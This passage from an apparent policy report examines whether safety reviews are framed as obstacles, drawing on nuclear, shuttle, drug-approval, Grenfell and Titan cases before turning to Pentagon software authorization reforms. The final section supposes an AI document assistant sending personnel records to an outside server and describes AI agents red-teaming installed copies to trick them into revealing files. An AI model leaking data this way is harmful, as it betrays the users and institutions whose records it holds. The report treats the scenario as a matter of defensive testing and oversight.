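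During that shutdown, workers found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining of stainless steel to hold back the pressure. The lining held and nobody was hurt, but GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) describes the corrosion as the most serious safety issue in US commercial nuclear power since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

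In an inquiry published on December 30, 2002, the NRC's Office of the Inspector General found that the agency appeared to have informally set an unreasonably high burden by requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant. Under the NRC's own standard, a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe should have been enough. The inquiry also found that staff had allowed the roughly six-week delay largely because of what an earlier shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*.

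The NRC's five commissioners rejected most of this. Their chairman, Richard Meserve, replied that one of the report's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading"; he also described the delay as "slight" (Meserve, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, 2003). An NRC spokesman told Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that staff had considered only the safety of the cracked nozzles, and the agency would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the hole.

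The spokesman was probably right, but the NRC didn't know about the hole because nobody had looked closely enough, and it had just agreed to put off the inspection. The refusal to photograph Columbia's wing has the same problem. His defence works better against the charge that staff knowingly accepted a terrible risk. The hole had also been growing for years, so an inspection on December 31 would have ended the danger only a little sooner.

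The NRC's own risk estimate is stronger evidence for the inspector general. The campaign group NIRS quotes an NRC analysis that found the added risk of running the plant could be "above the normally accepted guidelines" but would not be an "undue risk" to the public. NIRS complains that the NRC couldn't rule out a level of risk at which its procedures prohibited the plant from operating, and let it run anyway. The estimate was a range that included the limit, so whether the plant should keep running depended on who had the burden of proof.

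Nuclear regulators are known for making companies prove that a reactor is safe before it starts. Davis-Besse suggests that this burden can shift once the reactor is running. A shutdown then has an immediate cost that the operator can calculate, and the regulator has to order the company to stop instead of withholding permission. An official may well want more proof of danger before doing that, even if the written standard is the same.

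### The warnings that came to nothing

All three cases are famous because they ended badly or nearly did. Investigators started from the damage, found people who had been worried, and asked why nobody had listened. They had no reason to look for engineers who had objected to launches that went perfectly.

Suppose an agency's engineers raise 1,000 last-minute objections and managers overrule them all. Twenty of the objections are about faults that go on to destroy a vehicle. Investigators study the 20 accidents and find an ignored warning every time. Someone who read only their reports would conclude that objectors are always right, when they were right 2% of the time.

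Even so, the managers might have been wrong to overrule them. If an accident is 100 times as bad as a delay, the deployment threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, and an objection that is right 2% of the time justifies waiting. If an accident is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is about 4.8%, and the managers should launch. The accident reports can't show whether the managers were wrong, because they include the 20 correct objections but leave out the 980 mistaken ones.

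On the morning of the Challenger launch, NASA overruled one warning about a harm that did not occur. Rockwell, the company that built the shuttle orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. One of its vice presidents said Rockwell could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Another, John Peller, later told investigators, "we cannot prove it is safe", and added that NASA normally asked the company to prove that it was. NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and the launch went ahead.

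The Rogers Commission criticised NASA more directly over the ice than over the O-rings. It found that NASA seemed to expect Rockwell to prove the launch was dangerous, instead of requiring proof that it was safe. It also found that Rockwell's recommendation was ambiguous and that ice was not a cause of the accident. If the O-rings had held, Rockwell's warning would probably be forgotten, or remembered as a contractor being too cautious.

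But a warning can be right even when no harm follows. Peller thought the ice was unlikely to cause serious damage, but he objected because he couldn't rule it out. If Boisjoly had persuaded NASA that the launch had a 13% chance of disaster, he would have been right to object, even though Challenger would still have had an 87% chance of launching safely. A fair record would have to group many objections by how likely the objectors thought harm was, then compare each group with what happened.

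It would also have to include the objections that succeeded, which are even harder to judge. If Thiokol's managers had kept to their first recommendation, Challenger would have flown on a warmer day and perhaps returned safely. Nobody would have known that the engineers had prevented an accident, and Mulloy might have complained for years that Thiokol had invented a temperature rule the night before a launch.

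These cases are therefore poor evidence of how often reviewers are right, but better evidence that a demand for proof of danger can be impossible to meet even when the danger is real. The proof may require days the objector doesn't have, or an inspection that someone else has to approve. To find out how often that happens, an institution would have to record the objections it overrules, including those where no harm followed. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report ATO decisions and denials, but those reports might omit an objection that an official overruled before granting approval.

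## Does the framing change what people report and decide?

Investigators of the shuttle and reactor cases found people who had objected and been overruled, but couldn't tell whether they would have prevailed under leaders who talked about safety differently. When a leader calls reviews obstacles, people who notice a problem might keep quiet, decision makers might give less weight to those who do object, or a deadline that comes with the language might end the review before anyone finds the problem. Any of these could change a launch decision. Most of the research on these effects comes from restaurants, laboratories and drug regulation, which are very different settings from the Pentagon.

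### Whether people object

Managers tend to think less of people who challenge them. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Burris compared employees who speak up to change an accepted policy or practice with those who speak up to defend one. His field study covered store managers and their supervisors at 281 restaurants, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. Managers saw the challengers as worse performers and endorsed their ideas less. The field study alone can't show that challenging a manager lowers an employee's rating, since poor performers may have more to complain about. But Burris also ran two experiments, which can separate how employees speak up from how well they work.

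Whether a safety reviewer counts as a challenger depends on the accepted practice. If the institution always runs a security test, a reviewer who asks for one is defending normal practice. Once its leaders have called such tests blockers, the same request challenges their policy. If Burris's result carries over, the request would then damage the reviewer's reputation more than before. This is only an inference, because Burris didn't study a change of policy.

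*Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (Burris, Detert and Romney, 2013) notes that earlier research found both good and bad career outcomes for employees who speak up. But a friendly manager may not be enough to make people raise concerns. Charlice Hurst, who studied how employees warn their managers about risks, found that those with strong relationships neither spoke up more nor got a better hearing, though she had expected both (University of Notre Dame, *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships*).

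Some people keep quiet without any threat. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, interviewed staff at a large corporation about why they held back even suggestions that would have helped the company. They then used surveys to find out how widely people shared the same beliefs. The blog From the pages (2012), in *Implicit voice theories*, lists the five unspoken rules that emerged:

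- The boss probably identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

These beliefs helped explain who stayed silent, beyond what other known causes could. They don't always feel like fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's remark that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place".

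People who think they need solid data before speaking up have already taken on the burden of proof. In the launch example, a junior tester who saw two odd runs and can't explain either might say nothing, even to a manager who would have delayed the launch. A leader who calls objections obstacles adds to this existing reluctance, so it is hard to tell how much of the silence the leader caused. The surveys can't settle this, partly because people who have kept quiet may adopt a belief that excuses their silence.

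*The Bridge*, a research review from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, reports that employees who feel encouraged to speak up are more likely to do so. This is also a correlation, and confident people might both feel more encouraged and speak up more.

A small medical trial offers better evidence that leaders affect whether people speak up. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar and colleagues had 55 medical students assist at a simulated operation. The senior surgeon encouraged a randomly chosen group to speak up and discouraged the rest, then deliberately made a mistake. Twenty-three of the 28 encouraged students (82%) spoke up about it, compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged students (30%).

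The researchers assigned students to surgeons at random, so the surgeon's manner almost certainly caused most of that gap. The gap may be narrower among professional reviewers, who know more than students, have a formal duty to object, and usually hear from their leaders in a memo or a speech rather than across an operating table. But the students had less to lose, because the surgeon couldn't dismiss them.

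If people do become quieter, their silence also becomes weaker evidence that a system is safe. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and a reviewer would object to a sound system 5% of the time. If the reviewer would object to a faulty system 82% of the time, like the encouraged students, hearing no objection lowers the chance of a fault to about 2%. If the reviewer would object to a faulty system only 30% of the time, like the discouraged students, hearing no objection lowers it only to about 7.6%. In the launch example, with the cost of delay at 5, the deployment threshold was 4.8%. The institution should therefore launch when an encouraged reviewer raises no objection and hold when a discouraged reviewer raises none. Its leaders may not notice the difference, because they hear no objection in either case.

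### How much an objection counts

Burris found that managers endorse challengers' ideas less, which suggests that an objection can lose some force because of who makes it. Other experiments have examined how people weigh the evidence behind an objection, particularly when nothing has gone wrong yet.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. They argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them, even when the statistical risk is the same. In one of their experiments, all participants saw the same data on past failures, and some also read a paragraph about near misses. Those who read it tended to make riskier choices. The effect resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, but it appeared in individuals who had no shared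 history of decisions to defend.

Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that the effect depends on how people interpret a near miss, according to the abstract that Schneier (2015) reproduces in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and make riskier decisions, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more inclined to take precautions.

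This is closer to what leaders do when they describe a safety problem. A report could describe the two odd test runs in the launch example as "completed without incident" or as "unexplained anomalies, no damage". Both descriptions are true, and the experiments suggest that managers who read the second would be more likely to wait. But the participants made their decisions on paper, and none had to overrule an objecting colleague.

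Another group of experiments seemed to show that asking people what to reject rather than what to choose could change their decision. In *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993), the psychologist Eldar Shafir described two parents in a custody dispute. One was average in every way, and the other had stronger good and bad points. When Shafir asked who should get custody, 64% of participants picked the second parent. When he asked who should be denied custody, 55% picked the same parent. If the wording made no difference, the two figures would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 119%. Shafir proposed that people look for reasons to choose an option when choosing and for reasons to reject one when rejecting.

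If that were right, "Why should we launch this?" and "Why shouldn't we?" would draw attention to different evidence about the same system, but replications have not supported the effect. Many Labs 2 (2018), a large replication of well-known psychology experiments, tried the custody problem on thousands of people and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and Compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two gave results like the original, two gave the opposite and four showed no effect. On average, there was no effect.

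A simpler effect of wording is more relevant to the burden of proof. The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Yaacov Schul asked people to narrow down a list by either picking options to keep or crossing out the rest. People who crossed options out ended up with longer lists because they kept options they were unsure about, which people picking options left off. An official who must find grounds to stop a system would presumably let more doubtful systems through than one who must find grounds to approve it. But this effect comes from changing the task, and a leader who only complains about blockers hasn't necessarily changed the official's task.

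### What deadlines did to drug reviews

The best evidence on deadlines comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug can go on sale. A company has to show that its drug is safe and effective, so the side that wants to deploy has the burden of proof. For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit on its reviews. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines, which were six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others, shortened to 10 from 1997.

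A drug isn't approved automatically when the FDA misses a deadline, so it stays off the market by default. But the FDA had promised to decide 90% of applications on time, and it could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff if it fell short.

The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For other drugs, the peak came at 12 months, then moved to 10 months when Congress shortened the deadline. The deadlines almost certainly caused the peak, because few other explanations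 could account for it moving when the law changed.

It is harder to show that the last-minute approvals were worse. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of drugs approved close to a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the most serious warnings on US drug labels.

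The FDA disputed this immediately. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency couldn't reproduce the numbers and that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton had said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline. Carpenter himself later counted 88 such approvals out of 314, or 28%, so the two sides were probably counting differently. The agency also described the deadlines as guidelines that its managers could miss, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's head of drugs, told CTV News that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" (*FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*).

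Carpenter published a correction in July. He admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new rates of problems as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. The correction reduced the estimated rate for near-deadline drugs from nearly five times that of the others to three times. A few warnings could make that much difference because problems were rare, with about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others affected in the corrected figures.

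The 2012 paper compared 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each drug treats, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. Both estimates are imprecise. Their 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors, run from about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and from about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

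Carpenter and his co-authors suspect that the harm comes from hurrying the last steps of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the label's wording. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed earlier. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise labels. A hurried reviewer might therefore rightly approve a drug but leave out a warning about who shouldn't take it.

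Another possible explanation is that reviewers approve easy drugs early and take until the deadline over the worrying ones, which would have had more problems however long the review lasted. To test this, Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved after a similar length of review before the deadlines existed, and got similar results. This makes the explanation less likely, but drugs and the ways of detecting their side effects had also changed between the two periods.

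The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 paper contains data errors and leaves out obvious confounding variables. After correcting for these, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". They were defending their employer, but Carpenter had already had to correct his data once. A later FDA analysis by Schick, Miller and colleagues, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), found that most of the easily measured information in a drug review doesn't predict later safety problems. If the review file contains no sign of a danger, reviewers wouldn't find it by spending another month on the file.

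Researchers outside the dispute have since found the same association. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that drugs approved near the deadline had significantly more safety events. Many of these drugs must also have been in Carpenter's data, so this isn't a fully independent test. Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* adds that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had significantly fewer events, so a short review isn't a bad sign in itself and may just mean that the drug was easy to judge.

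### Rushing without a directive

Regulators also rush when nobody has set a deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that approvals surge in December in the United States, Europe and Asia, although official targets differ across these regions. Approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. The FDA reports its output by a fiscal year that ends in September, so a rush to meet an annual quota would come in September, not December. The paper attributes the surges to officials wanting to finish pending work before a break.

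Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than similar drugs approved at other times. The estimate is statistically significant for Europe but only borderline for the United States. The researchers found no sign that companies timed their applications to get a December decision, or that December drugs were more novel. Drugs approved in years with an especially busy December had even more reports, as one would expect if rushing were the cause.

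This is probably better evidence of cause than the deadline studies, because a drug's difficulty is less likely to explain why its review runs to the end of the year than why it runs to its own deadline. It is also a reason not to blame leaders too much. If officials hurry before Thanksgiving without anyone telling them to, some of the hurry at the Pentagon would remain even if Hegseth withdrew his memo.

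The paper also considers why hurried officials approve drugs instead of rejecting them. An approval shows up immediately in the agency's output, while any harm from the drug may take years to appear. Nobody ever sees the harm that a rejection prevented. The Pentagon's monthly reports on deployment speed have the same bias.

More adverse effects don't necessarily mean that patients were worse off. Cohen and colleagues attributed between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year to December approvals, but their estimate relies on reports of suspected side effects, and they couldn't count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are too cautious for most of the year, December's standard may be closer to the right one. The studies provide some evidence about the chance that something officials approve is faulty, but almost none about the harm from holding back a sound drug.

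Regulators can also speed up drug development without a tighter deadline. Since 2012 the FDA has given promising drugs for serious conditions a "breakthrough" designation, which gets the company extra advice from senior regulators on trial design. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from a think tank that promotes innovation, summarises a study in which the designation cut late-stage development time by 23%. Inexperienced companies saved the most time in the final stage. The study found drugs in the programme as safe after approval as similar drugs outside it, but serious safety problems are rare, so it could have missed a modest difference. The FDA achieved this by giving companies more of its reviewers' attention, which is hard to do when the office is short of staff.

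### Deregulation before Grenfell

Drug reviewers had a deadline, but as far as these studies show, no leader called their work an obstacle. The leaders of British officials responsible for fire safety did something close to that. On June 14, 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, through combustible cladding and killed 72 people. The public inquiry published its final report in September 2024.

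From 2010 the government had campaigned against "red tape". A department that wanted a new regulation had to find savings for business elsewhere, at first equal to the cost of the new rule, then twice the cost and eventually three times. Anyone who wanted a stricter safety rule therefore had to show that it was worth having and also find other rules to remove.

In 2013 the coroner who had investigated a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower, asked the housing department to review its fire safety guidance for builders. The department promised a new version but had not produced one when Grenfell Tower burned four years later. The Grenfell inquiry concluded that the deregulatory agenda dominated the department's thinking so much that "even matters affecting the safety of life were ignored, delayed or disregarded".

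Eric Pickles, who ran the department from 2010 to 2015, told the inquiry that the campaign had never applied to building regulations. The inquiry rejected this because his officials and the documents of the time contradicted him. But if Pickles did believe it, the case is even more relevant here, because officials would have applied a campaign against red tape to fire safety while the minister in charge thought it was exempt. A Pentagon official could make the same mistake about which checks count as blockers.

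The inquiry had access to internal documents and could question the officials, so its account of what they believed is stronger than an outsider's guess. Its finding about cause is still a judgment, because nobody can rerun those years without the campaign, and other failures were older. The government had learned from a 2001 test that one kind of cladding with a plastic core burned violently, and it didn't tighten the rules then either. The inquiry described the fire as the result of decades of failure and also found that manufacturers had misled buyers about how their products behaved in a fire. The campaign may have delayed the guidance, but we can't know whether better guidance would have kept the cladding off the tower.

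### Warnings about the Titan

The Titan was a small submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. It imploded on June 18, 2023, killing all five people aboard. One of them was Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, which built and ran the Titan. Rush had chosen an unusual carbon-fibre hull and decided not to have an independent body certify it.

In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, listed safety problems with the Titan in an inspection report. The company fired him and later sued him. A few weeks after his report, an outside expert, Rob McCallum, urged Rush to get the Titan certified. In emails that the BBC published after the accident, Rush replied that he was tired of "industry players who try to use a safety argument to stop innovation". His reply is a clear example of the argument about blockers, because he answered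 a warning by questioning the motive behind it.

Rush had a case, because new designs often don't fit rules written for old ones, and waiting for a certifier to understand carbon fibre might have taken years. But his reply gave McCallum no evidence that the hull was safe, and McCallum couldn't test it himself.

In its August 2025 report, the US Coast Guard found that OceanGate had used dismissals and threats of dismissal to discourage staff and contractors from raising safety concerns. It also blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. In July 2022 people aboard the Titan had heard a loud bang as it returned from a dive, and hull sensors gave different readings afterwards. OceanGate didn't investigate properly and took the Titan back to sea the next year. As in the near-miss experiments, OceanGate seems to have given more weight to the vessel's safe return than to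 the warning.

The Coast Guard's evidence that people kept quiet is fairly direct, because former staff testified about the company. But Rush combined his language with penalties, so we can't tell from this case whether the language alone would have kept people quiet. Lochridge's colleagues would probably have drawn the same lesson from his dismissal if Rush had never mentioned innovation. Hegseth's January speech also combined language with penalties.

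The case also has the same weakness as the shuttle accident reports, since the Coast Guard doesn't investigate submersibles that come back.

### Has anyone tested a directive?

None of these studies took a group of safety reviewers, told some of them that reviews were obstacles, and compared what they did with the others. The evidence falls into two groups that barely overlap:

| Evidence | What kind of evidence is it? | Did a leader treat safety concerns as an obstacle? |
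|---|---|---|
| Burris's restaurants; Detert and Edmondson's surveys | Correlation | No |
| Burris's experiments | Causal, in a staged setting | No |
| The simulated operation | Causal, with 55 students | Partly, the surgeon discouraged speaking up |
| Near-miss experiments | Causal, for decisions on paper | No |
| FDA deadlines and the timing of approvals | Very probably causal | No |
| FDA deadlines and later safety problems | Disputed correlation | No |
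| December approvals and adverse effects | Correlation, with some rival explanations tested | No |
| Grenfell | An inquiry's judgment | Yes |
| Titan | Investigators' judgment | Yes, and he also dismissed an objector |

Nobody could isolate the effect of the campaigns that leaders ran against safety reviews, and the studies that could isolate a cause didn't involve such a campaign. The simulated operation comes closest to isolating the effect of one. Together with Grenfell and Titan, it makes it likely that hostile leaders reduce the number of objections, at least when they can punish people who object. The evidence that the word "blocker" would do this without a threat behind it is much weaker, and there is no good estimate of the size of the effect.

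An institution could test whether the framing changes what reviewers report and decide by giving them a file on an invented system, with a serious fault hidden in it and a cover note from a senior leader. Half the notes would describe reviews as blockers that delay urgent work, and half would simply ask for a decision by the same date. The hidden fault is needed because a drop in objections is bad only if some of the missing ones were valid. Some files should describe a sound system, so that the institution could also count needless refusals.

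If the effect were as large as the surgeon's, a dozen or so reviewers in each group would probably be enough to detect it. If the note lowered the share who caught the fault from 60% to 50%, the test would need nearly 400 in each group. To get that many, the Pentagon would have to recruit reviewers from across the services and pay them for time they could have spent on the queue of real systems. The smaller effect would still be worth knowing about, since it would mean one more missed fault for every ten faulty systems.

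## Can checks after deployment replace approval before it?

Many people who want faster approvals say they want just as much checking, but done while a system runs rather than once beforehand. That could be safer, because a system that was secure when it was approved may not be secure after a dozen software updates. But it can also let an untested system run by default until somebody finds a reason to stop it.

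Most US reforms since 2013 have kept the initial approval and changed either the evidence for it or what happens afterward.

| Reform | Main evidence | Who supplies it, and who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing authorization (2013) | Monitoring of all security controls | Agency staff; the authorizing official | After a first ATO |
| Air Force fast-track ATO (2019) | Basic controls, a break-in test, a monitoring plan | The system's owner and outside testers; the authorizing official | Before use, then monitoring |
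| Continuous authorization (2022) | An ATO without serious findings, live dashboards, yearly break-in tests | The software team and outside testers; the Pentagon's security chief | After a first ATO |
| Reciprocity guidance (2024) | An assessment that already exists | The first organisation; the second one's authorizing official | Before the second organisation uses the system |
| Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (2025) | Critical controls and automated monitoring | Mainly the developer; the authorizing official | Before use and throughout |
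| FedRAMP 20x (under way) | Security documents that a computer can check | The cloud provider; FedRAMP, then each agency | Before use |

### Monitoring instead of renewal

Federal agencies used to reauthorize each computer system every three years. Burwell (2013), in *Enhancing the Security of Federal Information and Information Systems*, told them to move to "ongoing authorization", in which officials keep deciding whether a system's risk is acceptable as new information comes in. Sylvia Burwell, then the White House budget director, gave agencies until the end of fiscal 2017 to have the necessary monitoring in place.

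A system still needed an initial ATO. After that, its agency had to monitor every security control, and the authorizing official could order a full reassessment at any time. Burwell warned that automatic data feeds would not be enough to judge a system. The feeds at first covered only hardware, software, settings and known vulnerabilities, so a person still had to check other things, such as whether staff knew what to do in an attack.

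Burwell's order didn't apply to national security systems, which include many of the Pentagon's. In 2022 the Pentagon conceded that its process "falls short in implementing continuous monitoring of risk" once a system has its ATO. Carroll found in 2026 that monitoring was still among the parts of the process that agencies across government performed least consistently. Officials tend to grant ATOs for one to three years and review systems again when they expire, which is close to the practice Burwell was trying to end.

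### A break-in test in place of paperwork

In March 2019 the Air Force began offering a "fast-track" ATO, which relied on outside experts trying to break into the system. Federal News Network reported that each authorizing official could decide how thorough the test would be. Frank Konieczny, the Air Force's chief technology officer, argued that a break-in test reveals more than compliance forms do. "I can be a very devious programmer," he said, explaining that he could get through compliance and still leave a hole in the system.

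The test took place before the system went into use, so the Air Force had mostly replaced one early check with another, which was probably better for many systems. The Air Force also limited the test's use. Konieczny said it wouldn't suit weapons systems, according to Nextgov's *Air Force’s New Fast-Track Process Can Grant Cybersecurity Authorizations In One Week* (2019), and the official guidance advised against it for systems designed without built-in security. According to the guidance, speed also helps security because delay keeps older and often less secure systems in use.

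### Approving the way a team makes software

Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had taken a more ambitious approach in 2018 by getting approval for its pipeline, the tools and steps it used to build, test and release software. It could then release updates without seeking a new authorization to operate (ATO) each time. Under an ordinary ATO, an official approves a system as it stands on a particular day.

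The Pentagon opened this route to its other software teams with the Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a memo that calls continuous authorization a "privilege". The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* sets out the detailed requirements. (DevSecOps means making security part of everyday software development.) A team must already have an ATO with no "High" or "Very High" findings, and must show that it can watch its security controls on live dashboards and respond to attacks as they happen. Outside testers must attack the system within 90 days and every year after that. If the Pentagon's chief information security officer is satisfied, the team gets an authorization with no expiry date.

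The security chief can revoke a continuous authorization, but that doesn't shut the system down. If the earlier authorizing official consents, the system can go back to its original ATO and keep running, though the team can no longer release updates without a new review. That is a sensible penalty for a team that has let its monitoring lapse, but it does little about a dangerous fault already in the software. To address such a fault, an official would have to withdraw the ATO itself.

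### Reusing and automating the first check

Reciprocity doesn't postpone a check either. The May 2024 guidance required officials to reuse each other's tests unless the risk was too great, but the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, described that exception more narrowly. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted him as saying that a Navy official should accept the Air Force's evidence unless there was a "tangible, substantive reason" to think the Air Force had not done its ATO well enough. A Navy official who thought the Air Force had done a good job, but planned to run the system on a more exposed network, would have more room to object under the written policy than under Sherman's explanation.

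Reusing reviews also takes staff. One Pentagon agency that had neglected reciprocity appointed eight people to use the process and wrote six sets of procedures to fix the problem, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General.

The language of reform became harsher in 2025. In April Katie Arrington, the acting chief information officer, announced a process that would use AI tools to approve software much faster, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authority To Operate*. She said she was "blowing up the RMF, blowing up the ATOs" (the RMF is NIST's Risk Management Framework). Yet the July version of the DoD guide to AI security allowed organisations to adapt the framework to AI but not to "skip steps".

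In September the Pentagon announced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has ten principles, including automation, continuous monitoring, reciprocity and a focus on critical controls. The principles don't settle how much evidence an official must see before a system first goes into use. Carroll considers the construct the most comprehensive of the reforms. She expects it to help mainly cloud software that fits into platforms the military already runs, and has doubts about its value for systems such as drone swarms.

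FedRAMP, a government programme, assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can use it. In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2023, Congress gave these assessments a "presumption of adequacy" so that one agency can accept another's authorization. An agency still has to sponsor a new service first, and agencies told GAO that the cost made them reluctant to do so. FedRAMP 20x aims to make assessments cheaper by letting computers read and check a provider's documents. It covers only unclassified cloud services.

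### What anyone has measured

Nearly all the published results are about speed. The Air Force said a fast-track pilot had approved one system in about a week. In April 2019, FedScoop's *Cybersecurity ATOs, faster* reported that one system had been through the process so far, and that it took five weeks. The two figures may refer to different systems or be counted from different dates.

One early comment on security came from Bill Marion, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, who had written the fast-track guidance and so was not a neutral judge. He said testing had found roughly the vulnerabilities he expected and no "big smoking hole in our process" (Defense One's *Air Force moves to speed up operating authorities* (2019)). The White House budget office said in 2017 that it was running pilots of faster approvals and might consider a "phased ATO", but Federal News Network found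 that the office had never publicly discussed the results.

Some reformers have advertised an ATO "in a day" or within 90 days. Carroll found that nearly all such claims come from teams that had already built automated pipelines and knew the officials they needed to persuade. The claims may well be accurate, but a newcomer can learn little from them about how long a first ATO will take. Carroll also judged the 2025 Construct too recent to assess.

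Nobody appears to have published a comparison of security breaches under continuous and ordinary authorization. Even a low breach rate under continuous authorization would be hard to interpret, because only teams with strong security qualify for it. There might also be too few systems to estimate the rate precisely. If 20 of them ran for a year without a serious breach, the true rate could still be as high as 14% a year, at 95% confidence.

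### Two proposals for going further

The boldest proposal is in *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* (2025) by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel chaired by Michael Bloomberg. The board wanted companies new to defence to compete on performance, innovation and price before doing the usual security compliance work. The Pentagon could then bring them up to standard gradually and "nail vendors with liability on the back-end if something bad happens".

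The rest of the Defense Innovation Board's proposal made milder requests: deadlines on ATO applications, easier reciprocity and more continuous authorization. None of these would matter much if nobody needed an ATO, so the advisers probably wanted to postpone paperwork and keep some form of approval. But they didn't specify what an official would have to see before signing.

They thought this could be done "without necessarily compromising on cybersecurity", but offered little evidence. To show that checks in advance stifle competition, they cited an article on competition rules for digital platforms, which concern market power, not hacking. They wanted the Pentagon to collect data on its ATO reforms, including approval rates, waiting times, cost savings and vendor satisfaction. Their list did not explicitly include breaches or how long it took to notice them.

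The advisers had suggested waiving a cybersecurity certification for larger vendors that already met comparable standards. The Pentagon has since gone further. On July 13, 2026, it suspended the certification's entire next phase, which was due to start in November, while it reviewed how to reduce the burden and preserve security, according to the Washington Examiner.

Carroll would keep a check before the first deployment but make it shorter and more predictable. Her plan for a new system works roughly like this:

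1. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies publish a list of critical controls, along with which authorizing officials cover which kinds of system.
2. A vendor meets those controls and gets an ATO from one official.
3. Other military units can then use the system without a second ATO, under a "presumption of adequacy".
4. AI agents keep attacking each installation to look for weaknesses. Security specialists call this red teaming.
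5. A "no list" excludes the most dangerous systems and missions from the presumption.

The vendor has the burden of proof in step 2. From step 3 onwards, anyone who objects has it, because an official who wants an exception has to lobby for a place on the no list. Carroll intends this shift because she wants the military to favour spreading a system once it has passed.

She agrees with the advisers that compliance is too slow and often has little to do with security. She also accepts that penalties after the fact may work for lower-risk commercial products. But she rejects their plan for the military because fining a company wouldn't recover stolen secrets or repair a failed mission, and some failures would kill people.

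Liability is also a weaker deterrent for the small companies that the advisers hoped to attract. Suppose a startup worth $50 million sells a product with a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion breach. The expected harm is $10 million, but the startup can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $500,000. It therefore has too little reason to spend on security. The Pentagon could require it to buy insurance, but an insurer would probably want to inspect the product first, which would bring back a check before deployment.

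### A document assistant and a nuclear command system

Suppose the startup's product is an AI assistant that summarises unclassified reports. Under the Defense Innovation Board's plan, a Navy office could choose it for its performance and price, and the startup would do its compliance work over the following months. If the assistant sent personnel records to an outside server in its second week, the startup would be liable.

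Under Carroll's plan, the startup would first have to show that the assistant met the critical controls, which might include limits on which files each user can open. Once a Navy official signed the ATO, the Army could install the assistant too. AI agents would then keep trying to trick each installed copy into revealing files.

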